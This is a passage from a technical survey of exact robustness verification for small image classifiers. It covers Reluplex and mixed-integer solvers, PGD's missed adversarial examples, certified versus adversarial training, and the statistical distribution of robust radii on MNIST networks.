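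The comparison is also biased towards cases that Reluplex could solve on the conventional network. Reluplex solved 81 cases on the adversarially trained network, but 46 of those had no exact result on the conventional one. If the missing cases were mostly distant targets, as seems likely, the factor of 4.2 may apply only to nearer targets.

There is some evidence that adversarial training increases distances in networks too large for Reluplex. Weng and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 1,024 units in each hidden layer against PGD at epsilon 0.3, and computed lower bounds on the distances to its adversarial examples. The bound averaged 0.147 towards the runner-up class. On an undefended network of the same shape, the Carlini-Wagner attack had found examples at an average distance of 0.104, which is an upper bound on the true average. The defended network's average distance was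 therefore at least 42% larger, assuming that the two samples of 100 pictures were comparable. The same argument gives an increase of at least 16% for random targets and 13% for the least likely class. Training against PGD lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 97.3%.

On a four-layer network, the bounds are conclusive only for the runner-up class. They do not show whether defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2016, increased the true distances. On the three-layer network, distillation raised the lower bound for the runner-up from 0.018 to 0.027, but both values are so far below the attack's distance of 0.104 that the true distances could have increased or decreased.

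### Easier to verify, but no less nonlinear

Reluplex finished more than twice as many L-infinity cases on the adversarially trained network as on the normally trained one. Carlini, Katz and colleagues hadn't expected this, because the adversarially trained network's adversarial examples were further from the original inputs, so the search started from a larger distance and should have taken longer.

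One possible explanation was that adversarial training makes a network behave more like a linear function, which would leave the verifier with fewer cases to check. The researchers tested this by counting the ReLUs that switched on or off between each original picture and the adversarial example found for it. The counts for the two networks showed no statistically significant difference, and the researchers had no other explanation.

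Their test compares only two points, but a verifier has to consider every unit that could switch anywhere within epsilon. A unit may be in the same state at both points and in a different one elsewhere, so adversarial training could have reduced the verifier's work without changing the number of units that differ between the two points. In later work with Xiao, Tjeng and Tedrake found that solving time tracked the number of units whose state the verifier couldn't settle in advance, which supports this possibility.

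Small changes to a network's shape also greatly affected how long Reluplex took. On Weng and colleagues' two-layer network, Reluplex averaged between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per picture, depending on the target. With one more layer of 20 units, the averages rose to between 4.7 and 12.6 hours.

### A faster solver and a different kind of change

Tjeng and Tedrake overcame some of these limits within two months. They trained a network of the same size and accuracy as the conventional one in the Reluplex experiment. For one picture of each digit, they measured the L1 distance to the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes. Their mixed-integer solver finished all 90 cases, while Reluplex had finished 6. Their solver could search for the smallest distance directly, without a series of yes-or-no questions, and use the closest adversarial example found so far to rule out whole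 branches of the search.

The slowest case still took more than 30,000 seconds. But in each of the ten slowest cases, the solver had found an example within 10% of the optimum after 300 seconds. It spent most of the remaining time finding the nearest example and proving that nothing nearer existed. On a second network, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, some of the smallest L1 changes altered a single pixel, while others altered quite a few.

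Tjeng and Tedrake also tested attacks that can only blur a picture. Each pixel of the blurred picture is a weighted average of the 5 × 5 block around it, and the solver searches over every possible set of weights. They tried 50 pictures of each digit. Some blurred pictures looked practically the same as the originals and still fooled the network. Of all the combinations of picture and wrong class, a blur could achieve 43% on one network and 47% on the other. For a small fraction of pictures, the solver proved that every such blur left the classification correct. No such proof is possible for unrestricted pixel changes, because a large enough change can turn any picture into any other.

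## Exact error rates on a whole test set, 2017 to 2019

The exact distances of 2017 came from at most a hundred pictures per network. Computing an exact adversarial error for the whole MNIST test set requires checking all 10,000 pictures, which was infeasible when Reluplex took days to compute a single distance. Tjeng and Tedrake, joined by Kai Xiao, made their mixed-integer solver fast enough. On one network, it took 3.5 seconds per picture and resolved every picture at an epsilon of 0.1. The network's adversarial error was exactly 4.38%, the first such exact figure for an MNIST classifier.

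### Settling most ReLUs in advance

A mixed-integer solver represents the state of each ReLU with a variable that is 0 for off and 1 for on, and in the worst case it has to try both values. Before the search starts, Tjeng and colleagues compute the lowest and highest input that each ReLU can receive when no pixel changes by more than epsilon. A ReLU is always on if both limits are positive and always off if both are negative, so only a ReLU whose limits lie on either side of zero needs a variable.

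Suppose a ReLU receives 3p − 2q + 0.5, where p and q are pixels with values 0.4 and 0.1. The input is 1.5. With an epsilon of 0.1, it can range from 1.0 to 2.0, so the unit is always on. With an epsilon of 0.4, p can fall to 0 and q can rise to 0.5. The input can then drop to −0.5, so the solver has to consider both the on and off states.

In deeper layers, the limits depend on those of the previous layer. Adding up the worst cases one unit at a time is fast but gives loose limits, while solving a linear program for each unit takes longer and gives tighter ones. Tjeng and colleagues use the fast method first and the linear program only for units that remain undecided. They also drop any wrong class whose logit provably can't become the highest.

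The network with the 4.38% error has 4,804 ReLUs. For an average picture, 121 of them remained undecided and 6.6 of the nine wrong classes were ruled out. For at least half the pictures, the solver had no cases left to split. Nearly all of the average time of 3.5 seconds went into computing the limits on the ReLUs' inputs. When Tjeng and colleagues computed these limits for every possible picture instead of only for pictures within epsilon of the original, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they used the same limit in both directions (so that an input could lie between −5 and 5, for example), no ReLU could be settled in advance, and the average was 77 minutes. With the full method, the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training the network.

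### What PGD missed

Four of the five MNIST networks that the solver resolved completely came from *certified training*, which lowers a provable upper bound on the worst loss within epsilon rather than the loss that an attack reaches. They used the method from Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which replaces each undecided ReLU with a simpler set of possible outputs that contains all the true ones. The resulting bound is loose but quick enough to compute at every training step.

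The four networks are convolutional, meaning their early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. They share one design, and each was trained for the epsilon in its row. The fifth network has two fully connected layers of 200 ReLUs, and its adversarial training used an epsilon of 0.15.

| Training | Epsilon | Test error | PGD error | Exact error | Vulnerable pictures PGD missed |
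|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 of 572 (12%) |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

At an epsilon of 0.1, PGD's 4.11% looks close to the true 4.38% partly because both figures include the 1.89% of pictures that the network gets wrong without any change. Subtracting those leaves 249 pictures that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within 0.1. PGD found one for 222 of these and missed 27. (Wong and Kolter give the test error as 1.80%, which would hardly change the share that PGD missed.) At 0.4, the same subtraction leaves 2,285 vulnerable pictures, and PGD missed 976 of them.

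The quick proofs overestimated the error by more than PGD underestimated it. At 0.1, the best earlier proof had put the error at no more than 5.82%, which was 1.44 points too high, while PGD was 0.27 points too low. PGD was closer on all five networks, although its relative advantage was smaller at 0.4, where it was off by 9.76 points and the proof by 13.51.

### Misses just inside epsilon

To find out which pictures PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues took the vulnerable pictures of the four certified networks and grouped them by exact radius into bins 0.01 wide. They ran PGD on each picture from one random starting point. PGD was very successful when the radius was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the radius approached epsilon.

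Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the *basin of attraction* of some adversarial example, which is the set of starting points from which PGD's steps lead to that example. With one random start, the chance of success is therefore the share of the allowed region that these basins cover. If the distance to the nearest adversarial example is well below epsilon, the region usually has room for many others, and their basins are likely to cover more of it. There may be few others if that distance is only just below epsilon.

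PGD can often find adversarial examples even when they are rare, though. In the two-input network from the first section, the radius at (0, 0) is 0.5. At an epsilon of 0.51, adversarial examples fill only 1% of the allowed square, yet PGD reaches one from three quarters of the starting points. In the remaining quarter, both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. With ten random starts, PGD would fail about once in a million attempts. In a linear classifier with two classes, PGD would reach the worst corner of the region from any start, however close the radius was to epsilon. The falling success rate is therefore evidence that the certified networks are not linear over the whole region.

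The misses are compatible with the Carlini-Wagner attack's good average distances. An attack that overestimates every radius by 10% misses exactly those pictures whose radius is between 91% and 100% of epsilon. Training for a particular epsilon probably puts many radii in that range, because it pushes adversarial examples outwards but doesn't always move them beyond epsilon.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore warned that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside epsilon.

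### How many ReLUs can change state

The number of undecided ReLUs is also a rough measure of how nonlinear a network is near a picture. If there were none, the network would be exactly linear for every change within epsilon. Tjeng and colleagues compared the certified network at 0.1 with an adversarially trained network of the same design:

| Training | Always on | Always off | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
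| Certified | 1,553 | 3,130 | 121 |
| Adversarial | 3,383 | 875 | 546 |

The undecided units are 2.5% of the total in one network and 11% in the other, and the true shares may be smaller, since the limits on a unit's input aren't perfectly tight. This fits the linear account of adversarial examples fairly well. But the certified network is linear partly because 65% of its units are switched off throughout the neighbourhood of an average picture and contribute nothing there. When Tjeng and colleagues raised epsilon past 0.102, the number of undecided units in this network rose steeply, so training for 0.1 seems to have made it stable only up to about that size. Two other robustly trained networks had no such jump.

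Tjeng and colleagues think that the need to withstand perturbations makes more ReLUs stable, which would fit with adversarially trained networks being easier to verify with Reluplex in 2017. However, the adversarially trained network in the table was also trained with a penalty on the total size of its weights, and later counts suggest that the penalty mattered a great deal. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks of the same design. With adversarial training alone, an average of 1,518 ReLUs were undecided at 0.1 over 100 pictures. Adding a weight penalty cut that by about two thirds, to 505. Adversarial training by itself may therefore leave a network much less linear than the 546 suggests.

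Xiao and colleagues then made stability a goal of training. For each ReLU they computed a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input, and added this term to the loss:

penalty = −tanh(1 + u × l)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. If a unit's limits are l = −1 and u = 2, the unit is undecided and the penalty is 0.76. If they are l = 1 and u = 3, the unit is always on and the penalty is almost −1. Training therefore favours units whose limits have the same sign.

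Xiao and colleagues tested the stability term on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.1. The comparison network already had the weight penalty, and they had also removed its smallest weights and rarely used ReLUs. The stability term cut the number of undecided units from 278 to 101 and the average solving time from 6.4 seconds to 0.5. Test accuracy fell only from 98.94% to 98.68%, and certified accuracy rose from 91.58% to 94.33%. The network may not have become more robust, though, because the solver, limited to two minutes per picture, left 2.87% of the pictures unresolved on the comparison network and 0.05% on the stable one. The comparison network's true robust accuracy could therefore have been as high as 94.45%.

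Stability reduced ordinary accuracy more on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, while the number of undecided units fell from 666 to 54 and certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%. The comparison network's true robust accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28%, and the stable network's was between 20.27% and 22.74%, so either network could have been more robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more units that can change state.

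### Stronger attacks

PGD with one random start is a weak form of the attack. Mądry and colleagues had used up to 20 starts, and when the attack fails on a picture from one start, it may well succeed from the next. Some of the misses that Tjeng and colleagues analysed would presumably disappear under a longer attack.

Forty steps were not enough to remove them on the stable MNIST networks. Xiao and colleagues ran PGD with that many steps, and the solver bounded the true robust accuracy from both sides:

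| Epsilon | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable pictures PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% to 94.38% | 17% to 18% |
| 0.2 | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.79% to 89.98% | 39% to 40% |
| 0.3 | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% to 81.70% | 66% to 68% |

At an epsilon of 0.3, PGD overstated robust accuracy by more than ten points and missed about two thirds of the vulnerable pictures, although only about 100 of the network's ReLUs were undecided. Evidently, a small number of units that can change state is enough to keep gradient descent from finding adversarial examples. The misses were also larger than those on the certified networks at the same epsilon. This may be because these networks were trained on examples generated by PGD, so the remaining adversarial examples would tend to be ones that PGD doesn't find. That is only a guess, because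 the two studies used different attacks and networks.

Attacks that don't follow the gradient can do better. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) developed one for ReLU networks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. It lowered robust accuracy about as much as PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack did, or significantly more. The 43% at epsilon 0.4 therefore applies only to one attack on one network, and a better attack might have missed far fewer.

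Still, the warning about networks that only look robust proved right even for very strong attacks. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks to test verifiers. For each of ten inputs per network, they picked a random point at a distance of 98% to 100% of epsilon from the input and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network adversarially to classify the rest of the region correctly. Training on new attack examples kept undoing what the network had learned from old ones, so they trained on examples from the last 300 rounds together.

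They then attacked the trained networks with PGD, using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 adversarial examples planted in 26 networks. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured it, changing a planted example by less than 0.001 on average restored the correct class, so the region an attack has to find is tiny. The failure is still striking because the inputs were random lists of only 10 to 75 numbers, which give an attack far less space to search than a picture with 784 pixels. However, these networks were built to hide adversarial examples, and nothing suggests that ordinary training hides them so well.

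The planted examples also showed that the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had falsely "proved" some of the inputs robust, because a software package they share contained a wrong assumption about one type of layer. A 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on two other types of network. No verifier in the test gave a false proof on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the kinds used for the exact MNIST figures, but the test didn't include the solver of Tjeng and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition included a set of these test problems.

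### Comparing training methods

Two networks can be ranked by adversarial error only if their intervals don't overlap. Wong and Kolter trained a conventional network with the same design as their certified one. Its test error was 1.07%, but PGD raised its error to 81.68% at an epsilon of 0.1. Its true adversarial error is at least that high, and the certified network's was 4.38%, so certified training reduced adversarial error by at least 77 points.

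Adversarial and certified training are harder to rank. The error of the adversarially trained network of the same design is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%, because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 300 pictures. This network would beat the certified one only if fewer than 17 of those 300 had an adversarial example within 0.1. Its test error was lower, at 0.96%, but at least 325 of the pictures it classified correctly were vulnerable, compared with exactly 249 for the certified network.

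The stable networks of Xiao and colleagues allow a better comparison, since the solver resolved nearly all of their MNIST pictures. They began with the same design as the certified networks, but their adversarial training came with the weight penalty, the pruning and the stability term. The figures are adversarial errors:

| Pictures | Epsilon | Certified training | Adversarial training with stability |
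|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 4.38% | 5.62% to 5.67% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 10.68% | 10.02% to 10.21% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 25.79% | 18.30% to 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.84% to 50.20% | 52.21% to 54.07% |

Certified training comes out ahead at the smallest MNIST epsilon and on CIFAR-10, and well behind at 0.3. The reason for the reversal is probably its cost in ordinary accuracy. At 0.3 the certified network misclassified 11.40% of the pictures before any attack, against 2.67% for the stable one. There is one network in each cell, so the half-point difference at 0.2 could easily be chance, but a difference of six points or more is harder to dismiss. (Later certified training did much better.)

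The type of certified training matters too. A network with one layer of 500 ReLUs, trained with a different provable bound, had an adversarial error of at least 14.36% at 0.1, compared with 9.74% for the fully connected network with adversarial training. The two had almost equal test errors. The certified network's adversarial error could have been as high as 30.81%, because verification timed out on 16% of the pictures. Much of this uncertainty came from weights close to zero, which Tjeng and colleagues found were common in the network. When they set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the others, the range shrank to between 15.03% and 18.26%, while the test error rose by only 0.04 points.

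The exact figures also show that PGD can overstate the difference between two networks. At an epsilon of 0.3, Tjeng and colleagues tested a certified network with ten times as many ReLUs as the one in the table. Its error under PGD was 19.70%, three points below the smaller network's 22.70%. The true improvement was between 1.60 and 1.67 points, because PGD missed about a third of the vulnerable pictures on the larger network but only a fifth on the smaller one.

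## How robust radii are spread across a test set, 2020 to 2025

Adversarial error at one epsilon gives little information about individual radii, so in 2020 some researchers began measuring the radius of every picture in a sample and studying how the radii are distributed. If the distribution had a simple, known shape, a few dozen radii would be enough to estimate robust accuracy at any epsilon, which would save a lot of computation.

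### An early report of a normal distribution

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to reject suspicious inputs while a network is in use. Misclassified pictures tended to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones, so the network could refuse any input with a small radius. An attacker who knew this might look for adversarial examples with large radii. But if the radii of correctly classified pictures followed a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, the attacker would have to imitate the whole curve. The researchers tested for this and reported a normal distribution in 25 of 34 networks. They published the work in 2023 as *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*.

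The researchers had exact radii for only one of the 34 networks, an MNIST network with three layers of 30 units. They measured the radii to within 0.001 for the first 100 test pictures that the network classified correctly. They then applied D'Agostino and Pearson's test, which checks whether a sample's asymmetry and the weight of its tails fit a normal distribution. The radii failed the test, although the researchers thought they looked normal on a plot.

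The count of 25 comes from an incomplete verifier, so it describes lower bounds on the radii. On the small network, the nonzero bounds ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact radius. Because this fraction varies so much, the distribution of the bounds can have a different shape from the distribution of the radii. On a convolutional network, several days of computing produced no exact radii for comparison. The bounds also shrank as the networks grew, from an average of 0.023 over ten pictures on the small network to 0.010 on a network with five layers of 200 ReLUs. Looser bounds may explain this, since later exact measurements show no such decline.

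Even for the lower bounds, 25 is too high a count of networks that passed the normality test. Liu and colleagues accept a distribution as normal if the test's p-value is above 0.05, meaning that a normal distribution would produce a sample at least this irregular more than 5% of the time. Their table lists 12 p-values below 0.05, so only 22 networks passed. A threshold of 0.01 would give 25.

### Typical radii in twelve networks

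In 2025, Bosman and colleagues published a much larger set of exact measurements. They used 12 conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks that verification researchers often use. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluded any that the network misclassified, and searched a grid of epsilons from 0.001 to 0.399 for each remaining image. The measurements took 8,132 processor-hours in total.

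In the table, the last number in a name such as relu_9_200 is the number of units in each hidden layer. The means and minima are slightly too low because the researchers rounded the radii down to the grid.

| Network | Mean, training | Mean, test | Mean, test, in grey levels | Smallest, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 17 | 0.003 |
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 17 | 0.003 |
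| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 17 | 0.011 |
| relu_6_200 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 17 | 0.005 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 16 | 0.001 |
| relu_6_100 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 16 | 0.009 |
| relu_9_100 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 15 | 0.009 |
| relu_3_100 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 15 | 0.003 |
| relu_3_50 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 13 | 0.005 |
| mnist-net | 0.042 | 0.038 | 10 | 0.005 |
| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 9 | 0.007 |
| nn | 0.030 | 0.027 | 7 | 0.001 |

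The average test radius was between 7 and 17 grey levels. This agrees well with the exact distances from 2018, which averaged no more than 11 levels on two tiny networks. But each network had at least one test picture with a radius of about three grey levels or less. On net_256x6 and nn, the smallest radius was between 0.001 and 0.003, less than one grey level.

The 2.6% of searches that left a gap wider than the grid spacing were probably concentrated on the larger networks. In a separate run on relu_4_1024, the largest of the twelve, timeouts or memory failures widened the gap for 19% of the test pictures. The average gap was still only 0.003, so the means are reliable.

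Bosman and colleagues also measured two conventionally trained convolutional networks on MNIST. Their average test radii were at least 0.138 and 0.127, roughly twice the best figure in the table, although more than three quarters of the searches left a wider gap than the grid. But convolution doesn't guarantee large radii. Wong and Kolter's conventional network was also convolutional, and PGD found adversarial examples within 0.1 for most pictures.

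Radii were much smaller on traffic signs. A fully connected network that classified 80% of German traffic signs correctly had an average radius between 0.008 and 0.013, or two to three grey levels. So many searches failed on CIFAR-10 that the researchers mostly left those results out of their analysis.

### The log-normal distribution and how to test for it

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm has a normal one. Two numbers describe such a distribution: the median, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, or *log-scale spread*. The share of pictures with a radius below epsilon is then

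share below epsilon = Φ((ln epsilon − ln median) ÷ spread)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

Suppose the median radius is 0.06 and the spread is 0.5. Adding 0.5 to a number's natural logarithm multiplies the number by 1.65, so about two thirds of the radii lie between 0.06 ÷ 1.65 = 0.036 and 0.06 × 1.65 = 0.099. About 95% lie between 0.023 and 0.16. The upper end of that range is 0.10 above the median and the lower end only 0.04 below it, so the distribution has a long tail of large radii, which raises the mean to 0.068.

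Bosman and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It measures the largest gap, at any epsilon, between the share of measured radii below that epsilon and the share that the log-normal distribution predicts. If the prediction is correct, only 5% of samples of 100 radii will have a gap above about 0.134, so a larger gap counts as evidence against it.

Eleven of the 12 networks passed and net_256x4 failed. This hardly conflicts with the earlier report of normal distributions, although the researchers describe it as a contradiction. Liu and colleagues found normality only in lower bounds, and their one set of exact radii wasn't normal either.

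### How much a hundred pictures can show

Passing the test means only that a sample of 100 pictures showed no large departure from the log-normal shape. A sample of that size could easily pass as normal and gamma too. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the example above differs from it by at most 0.10, which is less than the 0.134 that the test allows. The gamma distribution, another common choice for positive quantities, stays within about 0.04.

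The test is weaker still because Bosman and colleagues fitted the log-normal curve to the measured radii, which brings the curve closer to them whether or not its shape is right. The threshold of 0.134 applies only when the median and spread are fixed in advance. The correct threshold for a fitted curve is about 0.089, and the researchers mention no such correction. Some of the 11 networks might therefore have failed a stricter test. The failure of net_256x4 is also stronger evidence against a log-normal distribution than it looks, since log-normal radii would fail the lenient test much less than 1% of the time.

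We can rule out a normal distribution for at least one network without a statistical test. On a sample of 400 training pictures, the radii on nn had a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.024. A normal distribution with those values would put 12% of the radii below zero, but a radius can't be negative.

That sample was part of a check on five of the networks, using 400 training pictures that didn't include the original 100. The radii in the two samples had similar distributions, but those in the larger sample failed the test for log-normality. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, especially when the data lie on a grid. The grid could have contributed, since rounding to steps of 0.002 in the example above can create a gap of up to 0.03, and the threshold for 400 radii is 0.068. But a test should become stricter as the sample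 grows, because a larger sample can reveal smaller departures. The simplest explanation is that the radii were never exactly log-normal and 100 pictures were too few to show it.

A master's thesis, Kielhöfer's *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), supports this reading. Kielhöfer had radii for about 1,000 test pictures on each of three networks. He estimated the 5% quantile, the radius that only 5% of pictures fall below, first from all the pictures without assuming a distribution, and then from about 30 pictures at a time, assuming a log-normal distribution. He repeated the second estimate 100 times per network and counted how often its 95% interval overlapped the interval from the full sample. If the log-normal assumption were right, almost all of them should have overlapped. They overlapped 95 times for mnist-net, 86 for relu_4_1024 and 81 for net_256x4.

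Kielhöfer concluded that the distributions are close to, but not exactly, log-normal. Some of the misses may come from his method, which approximated the probabilities by random sampling and stopped early if they all fell to zero. Still, net_256x4 did worst here and was also the network that failed the earlier test.

### Training pictures and test pictures

Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the training and test radii on any of the 12 networks, even though training adjusts a network to its training pictures and might therefore push adversarial examples further from those pictures than from new ones. They concluded that measuring the training pictures is enough to describe a network's robustness.

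With about 100 pictures in each set, however, the test detects a difference only if the cumulative curves are at least about 0.19 apart at some point. In the example with a spread of 0.5, making every radius 10% larger separates the curves by only 0.08, so the test would miss most differences of that size.

The means in the table suggest a small difference. The test mean is lower than the training mean on ten networks, equal on two and higher on none, and on average it is about 7% lower. These results aren't independent, because every network was tested on the same pictures, and the first 100 test digits may be harder than the first 100 training digits. But the 400 additional training pictures also had a higher mean radius than the test pictures on four of the five networks, and an equal one on the fifth.

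In 2024, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured larger samples on the thesis's three networks in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. They used 1,000 training and 1,000 test pictures, with 100 of each digit in each set. With samples of this size, a gap of about 0.06 is enough to be statistically significant. The training and test radii differed significantly on mnist-net, but not on net_256x4 or relu_4_1024. This is modest evidence, because three tests would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time even if there were no real differences. However, it fits the table, where the test mean for mnist-net is 10% below its training mean.

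Training pictures probably have slightly larger radii than test pictures on some networks. The difference is small compared with the spread within either set, where one picture's radius is often several times another's.

### Two networks at two epsilons

The larger sample also shows how much can depend on the choice of epsilon. The 2024 study by Bosman and colleagues gives the robust accuracy of two networks at two values that other researchers might plausibly have chosen:

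| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.012 (3 grey levels) | Robust accuracy at 0.04 (10 grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93.9% | 71.9% |

At 0.012 the networks look equally robust. They differ by 0.9 points, and testing another 1,000 pictures could easily reverse their order. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 is ahead by more than 31 points. A study that tested only 0.012 would have missed almost all of this difference.

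These percentages must leave out the pictures that a network misclassified without any perturbation, because relu_4_1024 got only 935 of the 1,000 test pictures right. If we count those mistakes as failures, its robust accuracy at 0.012 falls to about 88%. Mnist-net classified 975 correctly, so its figure falls less, to about 92%. On this count, the ranking clearly changes with epsilon, with mnist-net ahead at 0.012 and well behind at 0.04.

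The same reversal appears in the first 100 training pictures, even without the misclassified ones. At an epsilon of 0.012, mnist-net scored 100% and relu_4_1024 scored 93%, but at 0.04 they scored 49% and 66%. Bosman and colleagues also found that relu_4_1024 is more robust than net_256x6 below 0.06 and less robust above 0.08. Not every pair changes places, since relu_4_1024 was more robust than nn at every epsilon.

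If the radii were log-normal, two points on the curve would be enough to recover the rest of it. For mnist-net in the larger sample, 5.2% of the radii lie below 0.012, which puts 0.012 at 1.63 spreads below the median on the log scale. Another 54.4% lie between 0.012 and 0.04, which puts 0.04 at 0.24 spreads above the median. The logarithms of the two epsilons differ by 1.20, so

spread = 1.20 ÷ (1.63 + 0.24) = 0.64

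and the median is 0.034. The same calculation for relu_4_1024 gives a spread of 1.25 and a median of 0.082. We can check both curves against the published means from the first 100 pictures:

| Network | Fitted median | Fitted spread | Mean predicted by the fit | Published means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 0.034 | 0.64 | 0.042 | 0.038 and 0.042 |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.082 | 1.25 | 0.179 | 0.068 and 0.073 |

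The fit works well for mnist-net but fails badly for relu_4_1024. It predicts that 24% of the radii on relu_4_1024 exceed 0.2 and 10% exceed 0.4, but the published plots for the first 100 pictures end at 0.2. This network has too many very fragile pictures for a log-normal distribution with its mean. A log-normal curve with a mean of 0.07 can't come much closer than 0.05 to both measured points at once. That gap is well within the 0.134 that the test allows for 100 pictures, which explains how relu_4_1024 could pass. With 935 pictures, the corrected threshold is about 0.03, so the network would fail.

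A normal curve through the same two points has a mean of 0.057, which is too low but much closer to the published means than 0.179. For relu_4_1024, at least, the older idea of a normal distribution is the better approximation.

### Why the radii might be roughly log-normal

As a tentative explanation, Bosman and colleagues suggest that a picture's gradient may influence its radius, since Chmiel and others reported in 2021 that the gradients of conventionally trained networks are close to log-normal. Bosman and colleagues say that how the gradient influences the radius is unknown, and they leave the question to future work.

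The linear account of adversarial examples suggests how it could work. In a linear classifier, the radius is the logit margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, so

ln radius = ln margin − ln (L1 norm of the gradient)

If both terms on the right are normally distributed and independent, the logarithm of the radius on the left is also normally distributed, so the radius is log-normal. But this explanation works only if the margins are also log-normal or vary little from picture to picture. Chmiel and others studied gradients of the training loss inside the network, so their finding would also have to hold for the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, which the formula uses. The explanation also assumes that the network is nearly linear between the picture and its nearest adversarial example. Judging by the exact distances from 2018, this is only roughly true.

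Researchers could test this explanation by comparing each picture's margin and gradient with its exact radius. The test would require little computation, because a margin and a gradient take a fraction of a second to compute.

There may be nothing specific to explain. A radius can't be negative, and most pictures have moderate radii while a few have large ones. Many distributions look like that, and a sample of 100 can't reliably tell them apart. The shape also varies between networks. The radii on the two conventional convolutional networks failed the log-normal test, as did those on the traffic-sign network, although the unresolved searches make these results hard to interpret. (Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks failed it too.)

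### Summarising a distribution in one number

Computing a full distribution takes a lot of running time. The radii of the roughly 1,000 test pictures took 4,049 hours on mnist-net and 10,792 hours on relu_4_1024, according to Kielhöfer. A distribution is also awkward for choosing between networks, because the choice may depend on which part of the curve one looks at.

In *Robustness Margin* (2025), Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed using a low quantile of the distribution as a single measure. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, such as 5%, and the *robustness margin* is the largest epsilon at which no more than that share of correctly classified pictures can become misclassified. The usual approach is to fix epsilon and measure the failure rate. The researchers argue that people in many fields already know what failure rate they can accept, while few know what epsilon means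 for their task.

The margin can be estimated in two ways. The first sorts the measured radii and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. With 100 pictures and a failure rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the margin runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. This method needs many pictures because the estimate depends only on the most fragile ones. With 20 pictures, there is a 36% chance that none belongs to the most fragile 5%, and then even the smallest measured radius is too large. The second method assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, so every picture contributes to the estimate through the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms.

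Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the methods on random samples of the radii they already had for mnist-net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. The log-normal method needed about 100 pictures to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the other method needed at least 200. The researchers also judged the log-normal method accurate at every sample size, but their criterion was weak. They drew 1,000 samples of each size and checked that the range covered by nearly all the resulting intervals overlapped the best available estimate, which can happen even if many individual intervals miss the true value. The thesis had counted individual intervals on the same three networks, with a different log-normal method, and found that up to 19% didn't overlap the estimate from the full sample.

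The robustness margin also hides some of the differences that a single epsilon hides. Kielhöfer and colleagues rate mnist-net and relu_4_1024 as equally robust at a failure rate of 5%. The thesis reports a 5% quantile between 0.009 and 0.017 for the first and between 0.007 and 0.015 for the second, or about two to four grey levels for both. Yet at an epsilon of 0.04, their robust accuracies are more than 31 points apart. Their mean radii on the test pictures, 0.038 and 0.068, reflect that difference but don't show that their most fragile pictures are about equally fragile.

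Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that a different failure rate could change the ranking. The tie at 5% may be more useful to someone who can tolerate few failures, because the least robust pictures matter more in that case than a typical one. The median is more informative for someone who wants to know how far an attacker must usually go.

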